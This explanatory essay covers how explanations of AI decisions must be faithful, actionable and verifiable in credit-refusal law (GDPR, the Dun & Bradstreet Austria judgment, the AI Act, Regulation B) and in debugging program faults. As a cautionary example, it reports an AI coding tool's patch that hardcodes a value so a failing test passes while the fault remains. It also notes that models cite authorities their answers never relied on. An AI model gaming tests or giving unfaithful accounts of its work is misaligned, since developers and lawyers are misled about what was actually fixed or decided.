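# What explanations of AI systems must support in legal review and software debugging

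## Who uses explanations of AI output, and the three tests they must pass

An explanation of an AI system is an account of why the system gave a particular output. It may consist of words, numbers, computer code or references to other documents. Research on producing such explanations is called explainable AI, a term the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency introduced in 2016, according to *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026). Programmers have dealt for much longer with the related problem of explaining why an ordinary program failed. Lawyers and software developers now need both kinds of explanation to make decisions.

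Suppose a lender turns down a loan application, and the applicant takes the refusal letter, which lists insufficient income as the only reason, to a lawyer. Whether the lawyer should challenge the refusal depends largely on whether income affected it. A statistical model scored the application, and whoever filled in the letter may have known no more about how that model worked than the applicant does.

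A developer maintains a program that adds up bank deposits, and the balance of account 123 comes out too low. An AI tool returns a patch with a note saying it corrects a missing deposit. The test that used to fail now passes, but the patch just adds 45.67 whenever the account number is 123. Whatever lost the deposit is still in the program. Zeller's lecture slides *Fixing the Defect* use this code as an example of a bad repair.

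A documented case resembles the lawyer's. In July 2025 Massachusetts announced a settlement under which Earnest Operations, a student lender, would pay the state $2.5 million (DLA Piper, *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models*, 2025). US law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing an application. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in its *Assurance of Discontinuance* that Earnest's employees chose those reasons from a drop-down menu and picked another reason when the true one was missing. It also alleged that software sometimes failed to generate a reason, and an employee had to supply one without knowing why the model had declined the application. Earnest denied the allegations.

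The lender's scoring system is a trained model. An automatic procedure adjusts a set of numbers, the model's weights, until the outputs fit past cases, whereas in an ordinary program a person writes the rules. Tajouri and colleagues use a credit model as their running example. It is trained on records of past borrowers. It takes an applicant's income, employment status, existing debt and credit history, and returns a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the applicant will fail to repay. The lender refuses anyone whose number exceeds a threshold. In all but the simplest models of this kind, nobody can read a reason for the refusal off the weights, so someone has to reconstruct one.

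A language model is a model trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. It can therefore write a legal memorandum, a piece of code, or reasons for its own answer. A coding agent, like the one that produced the developer's patch, combines a language model with tools for opening files, editing code and running tests. It uses these tools repeatedly until it finishes the task or gives up.

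### Four tasks

The lawyer in the first scene is contesting a decision about one person. Auditors and regulators do similar work on many decisions at once. In *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) distinguish the people who make decisions with an AI system's help, the people those decisions affect, and the lawyers who represent either group. They argue that each of the three needs different information. A wrong explanation also harms each of them differently. The applicant may spend a year raising an income that never counted against her, and her lawyer may drop a claim that would have succeeded.

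According to the Attorney General's Office, Earnest's refinancing model used the average loan default rate associated with the applicant's college as an input, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. The office also alleged that some versions of the menu of reasons lacked educational inputs like this one. A false reason in a letter could therefore have hidden the input that a lawyer would want to challenge.

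Lawyers may also check legal analysis written by an AI, which is a different task because nobody has yet made a decision about the client. A language model has drafted a brief or reviewed a contract, and the lawyer must decide whether to sign it or rely on it. If the draft relies on a precedent that does not support its conclusion, the opposing side may be the first to notice, and the lawyer is responsible for the document.

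Developers use explanations to find program faults, which are errors in ordinary source code that a person or an AI wrote. To decide whether to accept a change, they want to know how it stops the fault from causing the failure. Accepting the patch for account 123 would close the complaint but leave the fault in the program. When another customer reported a missing deposit, developers would have to search for the fault again, this time with a misleading comment in the code.

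A model fault is an error in what a trained model has learned, such as reliance on an irrelevant feature. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who needs to know whether an AI-assisted diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features. An engineer can try to repair such a model by changing the training data, altering the weights directly or retraining it, but there is no faulty line of code to correct. Retraining is expensive and may introduce new misbehaviour. If the explanation identified the wrong feature, the engineer takes on that expense and risk without fixing the original fault.

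One incident can involve several of these tasks. An unjust refusal might come from a fault in the model or from a programming error in the software that feeds the model its inputs, and the lawyer contesting the refusal usually can't tell which at first.

### Faithfulness, actionability and verifiability

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation identifies what produced the output. Actionability is how well it enables its reader to choose and carry out a next step, such as an appeal or a repair. Verifiability is how well someone other than the explanation's author can check it with the time and resources they have.

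Whether an explanation is actionable depends heavily on who reads it. An applicant who learns that her college's default rate lowered her score cannot use that fact to improve the score, because she cannot go back and attend a different college, but her lawyer can use it in court. Orgad and colleagues define actions as decisions that people would not have taken without the insight. By that definition, an explanation is not actionable if its reader would have made the same decision without it.

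Verifiability is harder to pin down because explanations make different kinds of claim. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses the example of an AI that says a maze has a route to the exit and highlights it. A person can check the answer by tracing the route, without solving the maze or knowing how the AI found the route. If the AI instead described which features of the maze weighed most in its answer, the person would still have to solve the maze to learn whether the answer was right. Fok and Weld treat verifiability as a spectrum, and the maze is near the easy end because checking the route takes far less effort than solving the maze. Even here, the check can confirm that a route exists but cannot rule one out, since a highlighted route that runs through a wall does not prove that there is no other route.

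Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to whether an explanation helps someone decide whether to follow an AI's advice. This is persuasive for a person solving a maze. But they limit the argument to such advice and set aside debugging and auditing. The argument also doesn't cover the lawyer with the refusal letter, because she wants to know what the lender acted on, not whether her client would repay the loan. She can learn that only from a faithful explanation.

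An explanation can pass two of the three tests and fail the other. Suppose a language model is used to judge whether prison staff violated the European Convention on Human Rights by reading a detainee's medical letters. It answers yes and cites Article 8, on private and family life. A lawyer can look the article up in a minute and start building an argument on it, so the explanation is verifiable and actionable. It may still be unfaithful. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) describes how a model can cite a real and accurate authority on which its verdict does not depend.

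Orgad and colleagues give the finding that "layers 7 and 9 interact together" as an example of an explanation that fails on actionability. Layers are successive stages of a model's computation. The finding may be true, and a specialist with access to the model can confirm it, but a developer who wants to stop the model from making a particular mistake cannot do much with it.

The third failure is common in disputes. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that two recent defaults caused the refusal. The explanation is correct, and she can act on it, for instance by disputing a default that is not hers. But neither she nor her lawyer can run the model to check it, so they have to take the lender's word. Mansi and colleagues note that legal representatives may be unable to audit an AI system, or to make sense of the raw audit data if they get it.

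### Convincing and faithful are different things

When readers judge an explanation to be good, they are judging its plausibility, meaning how convincing it is, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the standard statement of this distinction. One of its examples is a system with an extra component, trained on human-written explanations, that writes a justification for each output. The component learns to produce text that resembles human explanations, but nothing in its training makes that text reflect what the rest of the system did.

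They consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation, which the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. An implausible one would at least have made the judge cautious.

Asking people to rate explanations therefore cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject measuring faithfulness by whether users do their work better with the explanations than without. They give the example of an invented system that marks the words in a text that supposedly led to its output. It marks random content words when the output is right and random punctuation when the output is wrong. Users learn to trust the output when the marks look sensible, and their results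 improve, even though the marks contain no information about how the system reached its output.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect perfect faithfulness. An explanation is shorter and simpler than the process it describes, so it leaves something out, and a determined critic can always find an input on which the two differ. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use. This standard is awkward for a lawyer challenging the refusal of one client's application, because a method that is faithful for most applicants may have failed for that client.

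### Changing the stated cause

Testers check a stated cause by changing it, holding the rest of the input fixed, and running the system again to see whether the output changes. If the model is a function *f*, the stated cause is *c*, and the rest of the input is *r*, the tester compares *f*(*c*, *r*) with *f*(*c′*, *r*), where *c′* is a different value of the cause. Suppose a lender says it refused a loan because the applicant had two recent defaults. The tester sets the number of defaults to zero, leaves income, employment and debt unchanged, and runs the model again. If the score falls below the threshold for refusal, the refusal depended on the defaults.

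The same idea applies to text, where the tester deletes the words that an explanation marks as most important and expects the output to change. It also applies to reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *RFEval* (2026) requires that the reasoning and the answer take a consistent position, and that inserting contrary reasoning change either the model's later reasoning or its answer.

American courts use the but-for test to establish causation. In the employment discrimination case *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2020) described it as a direction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". In software, *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2003) defines a cause in nearly the same way, as an earlier event without which the effect would not have occurred. Developers apply the test whenever they correct an error and rerun the program.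 *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) notes that the cause is proved when the failure disappears.

Zeller observes that a programmer can repeat a run with one circumstance changed, while historians and most scientists can only speculate about what would have happened otherwise. A trained model is also a program, so if reviewers of an automated loan refusal have access to the model and its runs repeat exactly, they can rerun the decision with one circumstance changed. They could never do this with a human loan officer. Language models often choose words with some randomness, so a tester has to fix the random choices or repeat the run many times.

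*Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (2020) defines an intervention as forcing one or more variables to particular values while leaving the mechanisms that control the other variables undisturbed. Under this definition, "hold the rest fixed" applies to those mechanisms, and values that depend on the altered variable may still change. If the lender's software computes a credit history rating from the number of defaults, that rating should change when the number of defaults does.

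The result of a but-for test is harder to interpret than the test is to run, because most events have many but-for causes. The Supreme Court gives the example of a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. The accident would not have happened without both mistakes, so an explanation that mentions only the missing signal is true but incomplete. Zeller notes that the electricity supply is, by the but-for definition alone, a cause of every program failure, so he narrows the search to the smallest difference between the failing run and the nearest run that succeeds.

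The opposite problem arises when either of two causes would be enough on its own. If low income and recent defaults would each have led to a refusal, removing only one leaves the refusal in place, so the but-for test wrongly finds that neither was a cause. Checking the model's score as well as its yes-or-no result often reveals this. Employment law addresses the problem with a different standard. Since 1991, a plaintiff under Title VII, the federal statute on workplace discrimination, can win by showing that a protected trait was a motivating factor, even if it was not a but-for cause.

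An unchanged output can also be correct. Sadhu and colleagues point out that two different legal authorities may lead to the same verdict on the same facts, so a tester learns little if the verdict stays the same after swapping one for the other. The tester should pick a change that would alter the correct answer.

A test supports an explanation only if the intervention acts on the cause that the explanation names. The patch for account 123 makes the failure disappear by overwriting the result. It leaves the supposed cause, the missing deposit, unchanged, so its success doesn't show that the explanation is right.

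### What produced the output, and what permits it

A faithful explanation does not settle whether the lender was entitled to act as it did. Tajouri and colleagues distinguish explanations, which describe how a decision came about, from justifications, which give reasons meant to make it acceptable. In law, justifying an AI-made decision means arguing that a statute, contract or precedent permits it.

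Debugging has the same division. Zeller argues that a cause need not be an error, because an error is a deviation from what is correct, and a person needs a standard of correctness to identify one. In his example, a computer catches a virus from an e-mail. The virus code causes the infection, but it is not an error in the e-mail, because an e-mail is allowed to carry any content. Experiments can establish the cause automatically. Whether the program did anything wrong depends on its specification, and where no precise one exists, people have to decide.

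"Your college's default rate lowered your score" may be a complete and faithful account of why an applicant received worse terms. Whether a lender may use that rate depends on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal statute on discrimination in lending, and can't be determined by studying the model. Conversely, a lender might defend a refusal on a ground that its policy plainly allows but that played no part in the decision.

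A reviewer who suspects discrimination needs both the cause of a decision and its justification, because the legal rule depends on causation. The Supreme Court held that under Title VII, if an employee's sex was one but-for cause of a decision, the employer cannot escape liability just by pointing to another factor that contributed to it, even a respectable one. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that describing how a system works is not enough for the people affected by its decisions, and that justifications shape whether those people intend to accept a decision or contest it.

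In an AI-written brief, the justification matters most, because a court will judge the argument on its merits, not on how a language model arrived at it. A lawyer who checks every step against the sources could ignore faithfulness. But lawyers use these tools partly to avoid checking every step. A lawyer who treats a citation as a sign that the model worked from the law to its conclusion is relying on the explanation's faithfulness, even if she doesn't intend to.

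## What the law requires of an explanation

Most legal duties to explain an AI system's output concern decisions about people. In the European Union, they come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act of 2024. In the United States, the most detailed rules apply to credit. These laws set fairly strict requirements for explanations to be faithful to how the decision was made, but they do much less to help the person affected check what the organisation has told them.

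### A refused phone contract

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that an organisation makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It permits them if they are necessary for a contract with that person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person has the right to human intervention, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this was a right to an explanation, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble.

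The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, settled the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman, named in the judgment as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. When CK asked how the agency had reached this result, it gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good and told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data.

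An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The agency disclosed nothing more, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that it had complied. CK went to court again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out exactly what the agency had to disclose. The expert proposed this minimum:

- the personal data about CK that the agency had processed to form each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
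- the mathematical formula that produced the score;
- the value the agency had given CK for each factor;
- the precise intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The intervals matter because scoring systems often group their inputs. If everyone aged 25 to 34 receives the same number of points, CK needs to know where the group begins and ends to check that she is in the right one. With all four items she could redo the calculation herself.

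Even a correct calculation would show only that the agency's figures were consistent with one another. The agency could have supplied a formula it never used. The expert therefore also asked for a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's. A false formula would be much harder to pass off because it would have to fit everyone on the list, not only CK. However, the other people on the list also have data protection rights.

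### What the Court of Justice required

The Court of Justice held that a person can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful to the method used. A general account of credit scoring would not be enough. A description of equal weighting would also fail if the agency had reached the operator's result in some other way. In CK's case, the judges held that if the profile she had received differed from the one behind the refusal, the agency had to explain how it had arrived at the one behind the refusal.

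The actionability requirement comes from the purpose of the right. According to the Court, people receive this information mainly so that they can express their point of view and contest the decision, and they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must therefore be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step qualifies. The organisation can't excuse itself by saying its system is complex, and the person must at least be able to tell which of her data it used.

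The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Such a counterfactual explanation gives the result of a but-for test, so anyone with access to the scoring system could check it.

The Court did not say that a counterfactual always satisfies Article 15, and it left the assessment to the Vienna court. Whether a counterfactual helps depends on the data it mentions. One about CK's date of birth, for example, might help her lawyer allege age discrimination but could not help her qualify.

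The agency had argued that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more. Under the judgment, an organisation that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The Court found that such a blanket rule conflicts with the GDPR, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

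This procedure helps with verification because it lets someone outside the agency see the material. It also spares CK the cost of hiring an expert to analyse a scoring system.

### Must the person be able to check the explanation?

The Vienna court had asked whether information counts as meaningful only if the person can check that it is accurate, meaning that the decision was really based on it. The court reasoned that the right would otherwise be useless, because any organisation could supply incorrect information. It had clear indications that this had already happened to CK.

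The Court of Justice did not say yes to this question, which it combined with two others and reworded to ask whether a person can demand an exhaustive explanation of the procedure and principles applied. Its answer does not mention checking. Elsewhere in the judgment, it made the narrower point that CK can verify that the agency holds correct personal data about her, under a different part of Article 15. She can also obtain the credit profile that the agency produced for the phone operator, if the agency has withheld it, and is entitled to an explanation of any difference between that profile and the result the agency gave her.

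All of this helps CK catch the agency in a contradiction, which is how she first came to suspect it. But it does not let her establish that the explanation describes the calculation the agency ran. Even if she had an accurate copy of her data, the real profile and a clear account of how one led to the other, that account could be false and still be consistent with the data and the profile.

The procedure for trade secrets closes only part of this gap. The Vienna court had asked whether a court or authority could receive the secret material and independently verify that the explanation was accurate. The Court of Justice required the organisation to hand over the material so that the court or authority could decide how much to disclose. It did not tell them to test the explanation, though they may be able to do so anyway, and the GDPR lets data protection authorities obtain all the information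 they need for their tasks. But the procedure applies only when an organisation claims that the material is protected, so a lender that gives a short, false explanation and claims no secrets avoids it. The applicant would then have to persuade an authority to investigate, probably without any evidence that the explanation was false.

The Court had a good reason not to adopt the expert's list as the explanation, because most phone customers would find a formula, a set of intervals and a year of other people's scores hard to read. But a lender could give the customer a short explanation and also keep a file from which her lawyer's expert, or the authority, could check it. The judgment neither requires nor prevents this.

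### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. As worded in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, it entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must affect her legally or in a similarly significant way, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must provide the explanation. The right covers systems listed as high-risk in Annex III of the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness and many used in employment, education and law enforcement.

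Article 86 covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. It applies when a deployer decides "on the basis of the output" of a system, so it covers the decision of a loan officer who reads a score and then makes up her own mind. An explanation of the model alone would then be incomplete, because the officer may have had her own reasons. The article does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

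Article 86 is less specific than the judgment in CK's case on each of the three requirements. A description of the system's role must be true to be meaningful, but the article has no equivalent of "actually applied" and provides no way to check the description. It also leaves open whether the explanation must help a person contest the decision. The European consumer federation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively. The Court of Justice's similar reading of the GDPR's right to an explanation supports this argument, but the GDPR, unlike Article 86, includes an express right to contest decisions.

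It is also harder than it should be to tell when Article 86 starts to apply. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, postponing the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Many summaries simply describe this as a delay to the rules on high-risk AI, which would suggest that the right to an explanation was postponed too.

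The amended text postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. The European Commission's *Article 86* page, which shows the consolidated Act as of 27 July 2026, places the article in Section 4 (remedies) of Chapter IX. The Omnibus does not amend Article 86 or give it a new date, and its preamble confirms 2 August 2026 as the general date of application. Article 86 has therefore applied since that day.

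It is unclear how many people can use the right in Article 86 before December 2027. The right depends on a system being high-risk, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, among the postponed provisions. A lender could argue that until those rules apply, no system is legally high-risk and nobody has a right under Article 86. An applicant's lawyer could reply that Annex III already lists the relevant uses, and that legislators who postponed three sections by number would have named Article 86 if they had wanted to postpone it.

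The amended Article 111 is a more serious obstacle for the applicant. For high-risk systems that were on the market before Chapter III begins to apply to them, the Act applies to operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. The Act defines operators to include deployers, so a literal reading would release a lender from Article 86 for as long as it kept using an unchanged credit model from 2025. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but those used by private lenders have none.

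The exemption refers to the whole Act, so its wording favours the lender. A lawyer could argue against this literal reading from the preamble to the Omnibus, which presents the exemption as a way to give providers more time and let them go on selling existing systems without new certification. Explaining a decision to an applicant does not require anyone to redesign or certify a system. But a lawyer contesting a fully automated refusal has a much stronger argument under the GDPR and the judgment in CK's case.

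### Adverse action notices in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, require American lenders to explain why they refuse credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. A lender that refuses consumer credit must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and must either give its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Section 1002.9 of the rule requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. Saying only that the applicant did not meet the qualifying score or the lender's internal standards is not enough.

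The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that administers Regulation B, publishes an official commentary on the regulation. Under the commentary, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. This is close to the European requirement, and just as clearly about faithfulness. A lender that uses a scoring system cannot leave out a principal reason because it would puzzle the applicant. For example, if the age of her car counted heavily against her, the lender must include that in the notice.

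Regulation B also comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusal. If a lender's real reason is not on the form, the lender must not tick the closest one instead. Ticking the closest one is much like what Earnest's employees allegedly did with their drop-down menu.

A credit score combines many factors, so the lender must decide which were the principal reasons for its decision. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. Both select the factors with the largest gap *m* − *s*, where *s* is the applicant's points for a factor and *m* is the average for a reference group. The reference group is either the applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, or all applicants.

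The choice of group can change the reasons. In the following invented example the pass mark is 62 points and the applicant has 45.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 10 | 22 | 12 | 25 | 15 |
| Income | 20 | 25 | 5 | 38 | 18 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 18 | 3 | 19 | 4 |

The applicant's biggest shortfall is in credit history when she is compared with applicants who just passed, but in income when she is compared with all applicants. A lender could lawfully put either at the top of the notice, although the model and the decision are the same.

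Neither method applies the but-for test. The applicant is 17 points short. If she raised her credit history to the average of applicants who narrowly passed, she would gain 12 points and the lender would still refuse her. She would learn from the notice that her credit history lowered her score, but not that correcting it would still leave her short.

The example is simple because each factor contributes a fixed number of points. In many newer models, the effect of income depends on the applicant's debt, employment and other inputs, so there is no single number of points for income. The commentary describes two methods and allows any other that produces substantially similar results, but it is unclear what the results should be similar to when a model has no separate points. Lenders can use a feature attribution method such as SHAP to assign each factor a share of the score, but then the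 notice is only as faithful to the model as that method is.

Regulation B does less to make explanations actionable. Its commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address too briefly or how much longer she would have needed. The counterfactual the Court of Justice suggested for CK would have been more useful to someone planning to apply again.

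The notice gives the applicant no way to check it, so the applicant has to trust it unless a regulator or a court examines the lender's records. Lenders generally have to keep consumer applications, the information they used to evaluate them and the statement of reasons for 25 months, so these records are available for later examination.

In May 2022 the CFPB said in Circular 2022-03 that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal, and that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. The agency withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with many other guidance documents. The withdrawal did not change the statute, Regulation B or the official commentary. A lender must still give specific and accurate reasons, and none of these texts makes an exception for models that are hard to understand. Federal enforcement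 may become less likely, but states can also act. Massachusetts announced its settlement with Earnest two months after the withdrawal.

Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and lawyers who handle refusals there will need to check whether it adds to the federal duties.

### What legal experts made of four explanations

None of these laws prescribes a technical method. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed experts on the GDPR several methods developed by computer scientists to find out how lawyers would judge them. They contacted about thirty people, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of around half an hour each.

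Participants imagined they were a bank's in-house legal consultant. The bank used a model trained on German credit records and refused anyone whose predicted risk was too high. The model was right in about 81 per cent of test cases. Participants saw explanations for two refused customers, one whom the model had correctly classified as high-risk and one whom it had misclassified.

Everyone received general information about the model and a chart of the features that mattered most across all customers. Each person also saw two explanations of the individual decision, chosen at random from three.

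| Explanation | What it showed | People who judged it | Main reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | Average importance of each feature | 9 | Nothing about the customer's own case; little use for building an argument |
| SHAP, one decision | How much each feature raised or lowered this customer's risk | 8 | Charts hard to read; might show a customer where to ask further questions |
| DiCE | Two similar customers with a different result | 6 | Useful for reapplying; poor for assessing discrimination |
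| LORE | A rule that led to the refusal and a rule that would have avoided it | 4 | Opinions ranged from hardly helpful to fairly clear |

The experts thought most of these explanations were hard to understand, and some said this was true for them as well as for ordinary customers. They wanted plain text next to the charts. They also said the explanations left out information a lawyer would need, including the data used to train the model, the customer's final risk figure and the weight of each factor in her case. Some also wanted a legal justification, and one of them said the explanations mostly lacked the arguments a customer would want to make.

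Participants' reactions to DiCE, which produces counterfactual explanations, bear directly on the Court's suggestion in CK's case. A small majority thought these explanations would help a customer contest the decision, but participants generally considered them inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One expert expected customers to like learning how to improve their chances next time, but could not see how the explanations would help anyone assess discrimination. A bank can tell a customer what to change without revealing whether it treated her worse than others.

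The experts gave much the same answers for the correct refusal as for the mistaken one. One commented that what mattered was how the model worked, whatever the result. This is reasonable for someone assessing whether a bank has met its duty to inform. But an explanation that exposed the mistake would be the most valuable to the wrongly refused customer, and the study gives no indication that any of the four explanations did so.

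The study can identify problems but is too small to rank the methods. Only four people judged LORE, so one changed answer would move its results by a quarter. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional network, and most were academics. State and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions were leading, and they do not conclude that any method complies with the GDPR. Participants gave their opinions of the explanations but did not use them to contest anything.

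The researchers told participants to assume that the bank's explanations were truthful, so that suspicions of bad faith would not affect their answers. This made the scenario easier to judge, but it removed the problem that CK had faced. The study therefore can't show which explanation would best help a lawyer discover that a lender's account was false.

### How requirements differ between fields of law

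European law may require an explanation for people other than the person contesting a refusal. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya et al., 2024) compares her position with those of a company director who relies on an AI system's advice and a manufacturer responsible for a defective product, and derives a different set of requirements for each.

In its 2011 *ISION* judgment, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set conditions under which directors may rely on outside experts without breaching their duty of care. The expert must be independent and qualified, and the directors must supply all the relevant information and critically examine whether the advice is plausible. Fresz and colleagues apply the same conditions to AI. They argue that directors need more than a bare recommendation, because they are supposed to look for wrong assumptions, missing information and contradictions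 in the advice itself, and a bare recommendation gives them nothing to examine. Some legal scholars instead consider it enough for directors to compare the system's recommendation with their own experience and knowledge of the market.

A director therefore needs an explanation that a non-specialist can follow, with an estimate of the model's confidence. She also needs to be able to store it, because she may have to prove years later that she took proper care. Fresz and colleagues recommend feature attributions for her. A loan applicant needs much the same, along with a procedure for objecting and some indication of what would have changed the result. They therefore recommend giving the applicant a counterfactual together with feature attributions, because they think a counterfactual alone reveals too little about how the decision was made. They wrote this before the judgment in CK's case,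 in which the Court of Justice was more receptive to counterfactuals.

Some information that would help a director could do harm if given to the applicant. Confidence figures can let an outsider work out whether a particular person's records were in the training data. Showing an applicant the past customers who most influenced her result would directly expose those customers' data. The expert in CK's case ran into the same problem when he asked for other people's scores.

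Faithfulness, which Fresz and colleagues call correctness, is essential in all three fields. They consider it the hardest requirement to meet, since most current methods cannot guarantee it. As a substitute, they propose running several methods and checking whether the results agree. This is a sensible warning system, because disagreement shows that at least one explanation is misleading or incomplete. They concede that agreement proves much less. Several methods may share a weakness, so a court that accepted their agreement as proof of what the lender "actually applied" would be requiring less than the Court of Justice did.

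The law on product safety and liability concerns the whole model. A manufacturer wants to find defects and, ideally, to show that there are none. The reader is a specialist, so the explanation can be technical, and it can also be incomplete. A tool that detects only whether a model uses a protected characteristic, such as sex, would poorly explain why one applicant was refused, but it could reveal a serious defect. Even a method that gives different results each time may be useful, because the specialist can run it repeatedly and investigate what it finds.

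Proving that a model has no defects is much harder than finding one. The proof would require an explanation that is faithful for every possible input, and Fresz and colleagues know of no practical way to produce one for a complex model. They recommend using models simple enough for people to read directly where such models can do the job. Where they can't, they advise manufacturers to combine documentation with several kinds of explanation, which may uncover faults but cannot guarantee that none remain.

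## What developers need from an explanation of a fault

Developers can use the way faults cause failures to work out what an explanation of a program fault must contain, although no law specifies this.

### How a fault becomes a failure

A program can contain a fault for years before anyone notices. *AutoCodeSherpa* (Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury, 2025) describes a standard model of how a fault becomes visible. The program must first execute the faulty code. Its state (the values it holds in memory) must then become wrong, which the model calls infection. Finally, the wrong state must propagate to something a user or a test can observe.

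Suppose the program that lost account 123's deposit computes balances with this function, written in the language Python:

```python
def balance(deposits):
    total = 0
    for amount in set(deposits):
        total = total + amount
    return total
```

The fault is in line 3. A Python `set` keeps only one copy of each value, so a customer who deposits 45.67 twice gets credit for only one deposit. The program runs line 3 every time it computes a balance, but many balances are still correct. Negative amounts in this table are deposits that the bank has reversed.

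| Deposits on record | Amounts the function adds | Balance returned | Correct balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 20 | 100, 20 | 120 | 120 |
| 45.67, 45.67, 100 | 45.67, 100 | 145.67 | 191.34 |
| 45.67, 45.67, −45.67, −45.67 | 45.67, −45.67 | 0 | 0 |

With deposits of 100 and 20, the program runs the faulty code, but nothing goes wrong because no amount repeats. With two deposits of 45.67 and one of 100, the set drops one of the repeated deposits, so the total is too low and the function returns the wrong balance. If the bank has reversed both deposits of 45.67, the set drops one deposit and one reversal. The state is wrong, but the errors cancel out and the customer sees the correct balance of zero.

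A developer repairing this function needs to know the visible symptom, a balance that is too low, so she can tell which complaints concern this fault. She needs the location, line 3, to know what to edit. She needs the wrong internal state, a set with fewer entries than the list of deposits, to understand how line 3 leads to a low balance. She also needs the triggering inputs, accounts with repeated amounts, because without them she could not find the other customers with wrong balances or write a test that covers repeated amounts.

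The internal state also helps the developer judge a repair. After the patch that adds 45.67 for account 123, the set is still shorter than the list.

All this assumes that she knows what the program should do. A colleague may have chosen `set` on purpose, because the bank's network sometimes sent the same deposit twice. Restoring the full list would then bring back the duplicates, so she would need a different repair, such as giving each deposit its own identifier.

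### A fault in .NET

In May 2025, the maintainers of .NET, Microsoft's platform for building and running software, began giving tasks to GitHub's Copilot coding agent. One task concerned the .NET engine for regular expressions, or regexes, which are patterns for searching text. The task apparently came from LGL-Ben's *Regex engine throws index out of range*, a report of a pattern that crashed the engine on any text of at least one character. LGL-Ben added that as the pattern became simpler, the same error came from several internal functions, which suggested that the fault might not be where the program crashed.

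The agent's patch stopped the engine from going past the end of the text, according to the trade publication LeadDev, but the maintainers wanted more than a repair for one pattern. Kang and colleagues quote Stephen Toub, a .NET developer, asking the agent, "what causes us to get into this situation in the first place?" LeadDev reports that the agent could answer but did not apply its answer in the code.

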